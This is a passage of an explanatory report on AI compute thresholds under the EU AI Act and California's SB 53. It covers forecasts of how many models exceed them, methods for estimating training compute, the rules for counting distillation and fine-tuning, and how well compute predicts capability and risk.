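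The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts rely on the same database. The database includes only models that are notable in some way, for example because they are highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. The largest models nearly always qualify, but many models far below the frontier don't. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the frontier, forecasts based on notable models will probably miss more of the models above it.

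The number of models in a category also depends on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator or researcher who counted each released version separately would get a higher total.

### Have the forecasts held up so far?

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is a fairly weak test, since they took the main parameters from data that included those years. Some of the intervals were also very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

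Counts from after the period their data covered are more informative. Their model estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data showed 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand. By mid-April 2025 the count had reached about 30, with six new models in two months. At that pace it would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but well inside the forecast interval. Two models had passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-April, roughly on course for the median forecast of seven. Both comparisons use only a few months of data, too little to show whether the forecasts are too low.

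There is less evidence for 2026. Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, which fits a forecast of 32 new models for the year. But this was also an expectation, and counting the models requires compute figures that developers rarely publish.

Other forecasters were much less certain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026. Across those dates, its uncertainty ranges ran from a low of 25 models to a high of 2,007. It is therefore much safer to predict that membership will grow than to predict any particular number.

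The forecasts also do not give the number of models that the EU will actually regulate. Kumar and Manning point out that some models above the threshold will be available only outside the EU, and that it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose models. But companies that modify an existing model may acquire duties of their own, which would add to the total.

### Why the number of models near the frontier stays steady

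The steady 14 to 16 new models a year in Kumar and Manning's forecast follows largely from their assumptions. Let *C* be all the compute that developers spend on training released models in a year, and let *s* be the largest run's share of it. The models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 0.9*C* between them. If their average size is 0.4 times that of the largest run, which is a rough assumption made here for illustration, then their number is

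0.9*C* ÷ (0.4 × *sC*) = 0.9 ÷ 0.4*s*.

The total *C* cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier does not depend on how fast spending grows. If the largest run takes 16% of the total (*s* = 0.16), which is near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, there are about 14 such models. At 5% there would be 45, and at 50% there would be four or five.

The count is therefore stable only if the industry stays about as concentrated as before. It was not especially steady in the historical data, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's median projection for 2030 is 11, but its scenarios range from 3, if one or two developers dominate, to 56, if many can afford very large runs.

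### GPT-4 in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has not published its training compute, which outside estimates put at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how four rules classify the original model in 2023 and in 2026. Most of these rules did not exist in 2023, so the first column applies them retrospectively, as a researcher building a time series would.

| Rule | 2023 | 2026 |
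|---|---|---|
| EU presumption: above 10^25 FLOP | In | In |
| EU capability standard: matches the most advanced models | In | Out |
| State laws: above 10^26 FLOP | Out | Out |
| At most one year behind the best models on general benchmarks | In | Out |

GPT-4 was among the best models in 2023, but the 10^26 threshold would have excluded it. Its training compute was still twice the EU's threshold in 2026, although by then it was well behind the best models. Under the one-year rule, which resembles the definition proposed by Brundage and colleagues, it stopped qualifying as frontier around May 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which outperformed it on general benchmarks, a year earlier.

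Even the "In" for 2026 does not mean that OpenAI has the full duties for GPT-4, because the European Commission says the AI Act will apply to general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 only from 2 August 2027. OpenAI would also have a good argument for rebutting the presumption, because GPT-4 no longer matches the most advanced models. A researcher who lists "models with systemic risk" in 2026 therefore has to decide whether to include a model that exceeds the threshold but would probably leave the category if its provider contested the classification.

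### Fixed and moving thresholds in research

A category's growth can produce a trend even when no developer changes its behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten models exceed 10^25 FLOP in one year and that developers publish safety reports for eight of them. Three years later, 40 models exceed the threshold. Developers again publish reports for eight of the ten most advanced, but for only six of the other 30. The share of models with a report has fallen from 80% to 35% because the category now includes many models from companies that publish less. The leading developers are as transparent as before, but a paper that relied on the overall share might conclude that frontier developers have become less transparent.

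The category also becomes more varied. In 2023 the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so every model above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP was within a factor of five of it. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026, 77 models exceed the threshold, of which 24 also exceed 10^26 FLOP and two exceed 10^27. Any model in the 2023 category would have been one of the most advanced in the world, but one picked at random in 2026 would probably come from the lower part of a much wider range. If studies from the two years found different rates of some behaviour, the choice of models could explain the difference.

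One remedy is to move the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest raising the threshold in line with training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year. The European Commission gives a similar reason for its power to update the threshold, which is to keep singling out the most advanced models. Maldonado also wants a definition that moves with the field, but would base it on capabilities relevant to severe risks rather than on compute.

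Regulators could tie the threshold automatically to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. Erben and colleagues object that developers would find it hard to plan, because a competitor's training run could change their legal position, and that leading companies could influence the threshold through what they choose to disclose. Erben and colleagues prefer to have a dedicated body assess the threshold continuously, although this too leaves room for strategic disclosure. Researchers who use a relative definition face a similar problem, because the discovery of one very large training run can remove several models from their sample at once.

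A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the number of models manageable by making it harder to qualify. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run rises about 97-fold in three years (4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6). A chart of "frontier models" over that period might show around 15 new models every year, even though the compute needed to qualify had risen that much.

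Such a chart is suitable for studying how each year's leading models behave, but it is a poor guide to how widespread an ability has become. If the number of models that can find serious software flaws unaided grew from two to 150, a category that always contains about 15 models could not show most of that growth. For regulation, Kumar and Manning base the choice between a fixed and a relative definition on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Researchers face the same choice, and the answer may differ between studies. Studying competition between leading developers requires the relative definition, while counting the models that could help with a cyberattack requires a standard that stays the same from year to year.

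## Can a researcher tell which models are above a compute threshold?

A study that sorts models by a compute threshold needs a compute figure for each model. The developers of the best-known proprietary models don't publish these figures, as Digital Magazin notes, so outsiders have to estimate them. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described which models California's SB 53 covers, it relied on outside analysts' estimates that only a few exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

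European law requires providers to report training compute to regulators but not to the public. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that expects a model to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and should report the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which providers give to companies building on the model and, on request, to the authorities. Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on, but in late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies whose detailed summaries were still missing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

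### Counting operations or counting chips

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate its training compute with the formula *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one, so a modest error in either input would not change its classification.

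Both inputs are easy to get wrong. *D* counts a token each time the model is trained on it, and some developers use the same text repeatedly. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, the developer of a model with 2.6 billion parameters went through a data set of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Entering only the size of the data set would make the estimate 164 times too low.

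For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* should include only the active parameters. For example, a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens would have an estimated training compute of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters by mistake would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, far above it.

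When the developer discloses its hardware instead, the calculation multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that they actually reach. A worked example in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, concerns ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation this gives

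2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI had not stated the utilisation, so Epoch assumed it. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, and where a run falls in that range can decide the model's category. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100. At 30% utilisation the run uses 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, while at 50% it uses 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it. This is why Epoch prefers to count operations when it can. For many proprietary models it can use neither method, because the developer has not disclosed the number of parameters, tokens or chips.

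### Working backwards from benchmark scores

Without those details, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, a method known as imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates. Newer models tend to score higher with the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

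Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, by leaving out the known value and estimating it from the remaining data. For the last three rows of the table, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
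| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were on the correct side of the EU threshold, but those were easy cases, since the true values were at least 3.3 times smaller or 3.8 times larger than the threshold. The other two models had true values just below the threshold, and their estimates were above it. The test included no model just above the threshold, so it didn't measure how often such models are wrongly estimated to be below it.

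Epoch does not use this method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering. Their scores may be high because of that extra computation rather than a larger training run.

### Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch has combined these methods to compile a list of publicly known models above the EU threshold. The list runs to about mid-2025 and contains 33 models. Epoch identified another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

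Epoch marks nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It gives no number for eight of the speculative ones. A researcher could count anywhere from nine models, by accepting only the high-precision entries, to 55, by including every possible case.

The strict option, which requires good compute data, would leave three of the leading developers out of a paper about "frontier models". The nine high-precision models come from ByteDance, Zhipu, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and xAI. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies disclosed too little.

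Some entries are also so close to the threshold that small assumptions decide whether they qualify. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep the model off Epoch's list. But Inflection-2.5 outperforms the company's previous model, for which it had reported 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch assumed that the newer model used at least as much. Epoch's list starts at 10^25 FLOP, while the legal presumption applies only above it, so the rounded figure of 10^25 for the older model doesn't show whether the presumption applies.

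The list has two candidates for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 is clearly above it, at 4.6 × 10^26. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

The test errors give a rough idea of how much to trust the entries that rely on imputation. If errors of the size in the table are typical and equally likely in both directions, a model with an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, has about a 70% chance of actually being above the EU threshold. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, has about a 95% chance. Seven of the listed models have imputed estimates, and on these assumptions about one of them is below the threshold, though nobody can tell which. Seven tests are too few to give exact probabilities, and there is other evidence for some models, such as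 statements about cost.

Epoch grades its confidence on a different scale in its wider database, though both scales use the word "speculative". In the database, "confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. GPT-4 is "low-precision" on the list but "speculative" in the database. A factor of 31 either way would put its compute between 6.8 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes both thresholds. The grade reflects the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and data), so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade suggests.

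### Why the list cannot show that compute predicts performance

Suppose a researcher plots benchmark scores against Epoch AI's compute estimates to test whether models with more training compute perform better. Gemini 1.5 Pro will fit the expected pattern well because Epoch chose its compute figure to match its scores. Fifty more models with imputed compute would make the correlation look stronger without adding evidence. A study that finds that models "above the threshold" outperform the rest has the same problem if those models were classified as above it because they performed well. Epoch tells users to exclude imputed values from analyses of benchmarks and compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can.

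Excluding them doesn't remove the whole problem, because performance also influenced which models Epoch examined. Epoch reviewed releases from seven developers with enough hardware for very large training runs. For lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. That search could easily miss a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a bad model. The list therefore probably contains too few failures, which makes large training runs look more likely to succeed than they are.

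Epoch also uses performance to justify many of the speculative entries. It includes GPT-4.1 because it outperforms GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. It includes the video generators Sora and Veo 2 because people preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. These are sensible guesses about compute, but because they are based partly on performance, they can't be used as evidence that compute improves performance.

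Imputation is least reliable for unusually efficient models. They score as high as models trained with more compute, so the method overestimates how much they used. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Anyone looking for capable models that a compute threshold misses would want to find these models, but imputed data can wrongly place them above the threshold.

The list is still useful for questions that don't depend on the link between compute and performance. A study of how many developers of very large models publish safety reports could use it to choose a sample, since a few misclassified models would change the result only slightly. Researchers can also use it for rough counts if they give a range. To study how compute relates to performance, they can use models whose developers published enough information to calculate compute directly, including smaller models that aren't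 on the list, though this sample will leave out some leading companies.

Outside estimates of compute are too imprecise for comparing models just above the threshold with models just below it. Such a comparison would be useful for measuring the effect of regulation, because the two groups should otherwise be similar. But if the groups run from 0.8 to 1 × 10^25 FLOP and from 1 to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an error of a factor of 2.2 would place a model from either group outside both.

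### Which calculations count?

Even a developer with complete records has to decide what counts toward a model's training compute. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now do much more after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers also use models to write training text, known as synthetic data.

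Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. An outsider who applies 6*ND* to the published model size and amount of training text would put the model below the American threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 also counts the reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes it a frontier model in California.

The European Commission's guidelines go into more detail. They are not binding, but the Commission will use them in its enforcement.

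| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Excluded | Not mentioned |
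| Safety tests and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from | Excluded | Unclear |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have selected the ten without them. The guidelines do not mention the failed attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, but these would seem to count by the same reasoning and under the general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

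Exclusions let developers do useful work that doesn't count towards the threshold. A developer close to 10^25 FLOP could, for instance, shift compute from the main model to the separate model that scores its answers. Including everything would close such loopholes, but the total would be a worse measure of the model itself. Failed experiments mostly teach the developer's staff what to avoid, so a total that included their compute would partly measure the size of the research department. A regulator worried about evasion has reason to count broadly, while a researcher who wants to explain a model's abilities may prefer a narrower count, provided that it follows the same rules for every model.

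The Commission also asks only for estimates accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Even the official figures are therefore uncertain near the threshold, though much less so than most outside estimates.

Epoch's database records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure, and outsiders rarely know how much synthetic data a developer generated. A figure calculated from published details is therefore usually lower than the legal total. If it already exceeds the threshold, adding the missing compute can only raise it further. A figure below the threshold is less conclusive. Qwen-2.5 72B, the model that imputation placed on the wrong side of the threshold, has a "true" compute of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 27% in fine-tuning and private synthetic data would take it over 10^25, although there is no evidence that its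 developer, Alibaba, used that much.

A model can also cross the threshold after its release. The Commission treats all versions that the same provider develops after the start of pre-training as one model, and expects the provider to keep track of their total compute. A researcher who relies on an accurate figure for a model's compute at launch may therefore put the model in the wrong category a year later.

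### Models built from other models

The rules for counting compute are especially important for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher generates two trillion tokens of private training text, at two operations per parameter for each token, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, using another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the student's total is 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold.

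California has the same problem. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warned that a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a smaller one with similar abilities. He suggested that the state's Department of Technology may have to count the teacher's compute toward the smaller model's total, but acknowledged that this makes the boundary between models less clear.

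Curl also asked whether the original developer's compute counts towards a company's total when the company fine-tunes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. On his reading, the statute seems to count it. But the company may not know the original figure, and the regulator may not either. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute for Qwen, which many other companies build on.

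The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For models with systemic risk, a third of the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

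These rules can give very different lists of developers. Suppose a travel company downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^24 FLOP to adapt it for customer service. In the EU, the company would not become the provider of a new model, because it has added less than 1% of the original training compute. In California, on Curl's reading, it would have a frontier model of 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically qualify as a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough version. He proposes keeping the cumulative count but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in AI development. That would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. If officials applied the cumulative count without that limit, a survey of California's frontier developers could include hotel chains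 and banks that have never trained a model from scratch.

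## Does training compute track capability and risk?

Knowing a model's exact training compute would help only if it indicated what the model can do and how much harm it could cause. Good evidence links compute to general ability, though the relationship is looser than the thresholds imply. The evidence linking general ability to harm is much weaker.

### What scaling laws predict

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and researchers call its average error the loss. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as compute grows. A common form is

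*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*),

where *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining avoidable error.

Loss, however, measures prediction rather than the ability to do the tasks people care about. Pistillo and colleagues (2025) give the example of arithmetic in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it, and performance jumped only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an almost correct sum. Pistillo and colleagues reply that an exactly correct answer is often what matters. On either view, a smooth loss curve doesn't show when a particular ability will appear.

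Compute predicts benchmark scores best when developers change little else. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter post by tmychow, fitted a trend to these models and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, given ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

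The relationship is weaker across the whole industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log *C* + period + developer + remainder,

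where *y* is the score. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, the developer term captures a company's own methods, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model. Ten times more compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50% to about 69%.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in performance across all the models. It accounted for far more of the performance of the top models, at 77% for the best early one, Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best late one, GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the model's size. Mertens and colleagues report that compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. If that factor compares these two models, it implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, since Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10^23. A commenter in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates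 only 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly a tenth as much. If the lower estimate is right, compute explains less of GPT-4.5's performance.

### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, make the fullest case for compute thresholds. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but they consider all three correlations imperfect and do not claim that compute measures risk. The errors accumulate. If each correlation were 0.8 and each quantity affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

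Heim and Koessler argue that this is enough to decide which models deserve a closer look. They add that developers can't easily evade the measure, because with a given method, less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level spares university laboratories and most start-ups.

Some proposals match the burden of a rule to how well compute predicts risk. They say that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and perhaps some precautions that the developer can later drop, and that decisions about lasting safeguards should depend on the test results. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, although reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform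 harmful.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage system, arguing that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford more easily than start-ups. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations cover only the dangers testers have thought of. A compute threshold can at least draw attention to a model whose dangers nobody has yet identified.

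### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given level of performance with fewer operations each year, but estimates of its speed vary widely. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found improvements in algorithms equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, counting only the progress that developers shared.

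*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with a different numerical scale. In some of its estimates, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, though the researchers consider these figures unreliable.

Estimates of efficiency growth differ enough to change which models a fixed threshold covers. Suppose that training a model with a certain ability required 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Three years later, it would require 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency doubled every year, 3.7 × 10^24 if it tripled, and 4.6 × 10^23 if it grew sixfold. The model would still exceed even the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if efficiency had doubled each year.

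Efficiency also improves at different rates for models of different sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with the gain at a very small scale, 10^16 FLOP, which may have been only 20-fold. At 2023 compute levels, replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale). Another new design could have a similarly large effect, so a sudden change in the link between compute and risk is more plausible than Heim and Koessler allow when they expect it to weaken gradually.

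Some researchers propose correcting for progress with "effective compute". Like an inflation adjustment, it restates a model's compute as the amount that would have produced the same performance in, say, 2023. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed method and that the result depends on the measure of performance chosen. Using effective compute to study whether compute predicts performance is circular, because effective compute is itself calculated from performance.

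### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Two open-weight models from 2024 show how poorly training compute can track performance. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December. The usual formula for training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only its active parameters count, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The scores below come from DeepSeek's technical report for V3. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

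| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| EU presumption (above 10^25 FLOP) | Does not apply | Applies |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 51.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro with less than a tenth of the compute. Based on the trend found by Mertens and colleagues, it should have scored about 55% if the two models had differed only in compute. To reach its actual score, DeepSeek must have used its compute roughly 17 times more efficiently. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, and the exact factor would differ on another benchmark, but the gap is too large to be explained by how the models were tested.

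Ordinary algorithmic progress explains little of the gap between the two models. They were released only five months apart, and if efficiency triples every year, it would have improved by a factor of 1.6 in that time. The rest of the gap reflects choices made by DeepSeek and Meta. DeepSeek chose a mixture-of-experts design and used material from one of its reasoning models to improve the finished model.

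Models from the same company also differ in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. For difficult mathematics problems the factor was 186, possibly because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics. Training compute may therefore be an even worse guide to a specialised skill than to general performance.

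### Better data, better training and longer answers

Developers can improve a model without adding much training compute. They can remove duplicates and poor material from its training text, so that it learns as much from fewer tokens, or use distillation, fine-tuning and tools such as web search. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that current improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. They suggest a safety buffer, with the threshold set below the level that causes concern. To allow for a 30-fold gain, a regulator worried about abilities at 10^26 FLOP would have to start examining models at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

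Since late 2024, reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, have made these gains much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers had previously spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on later training. The new methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training achieve what used to take $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.

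Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it does not know the exact figures for either. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its "high" reasoning setting. The best models typically took about a year to gain that much, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only six months after GPT-4.5. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, also outscores GPT-4.5, with 2.16 at its high setting. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch analyst said he believed OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

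These results count against Transformer's earlier claim, made in defence of compute thresholds, that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 came out after the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, so their figures for the best models do not include it. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, because developers would soon exhaust the gains from reasoning that required little compute. The exception may therefore have been temporary, but it still affects any study that used compute to identify the best models of 2025.

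Models with the same pre-training compute can also differ greatly in ability. The LessWrong discussion puts both DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, and Kimi K2, which answers without extended reasoning, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 87.5% and Kimi K2 scored 49.5%, according to their developers. Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek's additional training, and part from the computation its model uses for each answer.

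*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more computation to answer could make a model below a training compute threshold as powerful as those above it. This has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times more computation per answer. Including this computation in the threshold is difficult because the amount depends on how each customer uses the model, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. A model's name and training compute therefore don't identify what a study tested. For example, GPT-5 has the same training compute at low and high reasoning settings but may give different results.

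### From capability to risk

The argument that more capable models are riskier has two parts. A more skilled model can help with more dangerous tasks, and people will use a better model more widely and rely on it for more important decisions, so its failures will matter more. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that greater capability can also reduce risk, since more accurate and robust models make fewer mistakes. They say there isn't yet enough data to tell which effect is larger.

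There is direct evidence that some lesser harms increase with model size. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) cites studies in which larger models produced more toxic text and memorised more rare items from their training data, which can expose private information. But these effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so they don't support a threshold at that level. For catastrophic harm, the case rests mostly on reasoning about what a capable model would make possible. Developers' tests for specific dangers provide some evidence about what models can do, but much less about how often harm would follow.

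Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and both depend on people as well as models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted model gives ten hostile groups a 3% chance each of carrying out a serious attack, while a weaker open-weight model gives 100 groups a 2% chance each. The expected number of attacks is 0.3 with the stronger model and 2 with the weaker one. Safeguards also affect risk. Hooker compares two models trained with the same compute, which therefore fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although only one has had safety training.

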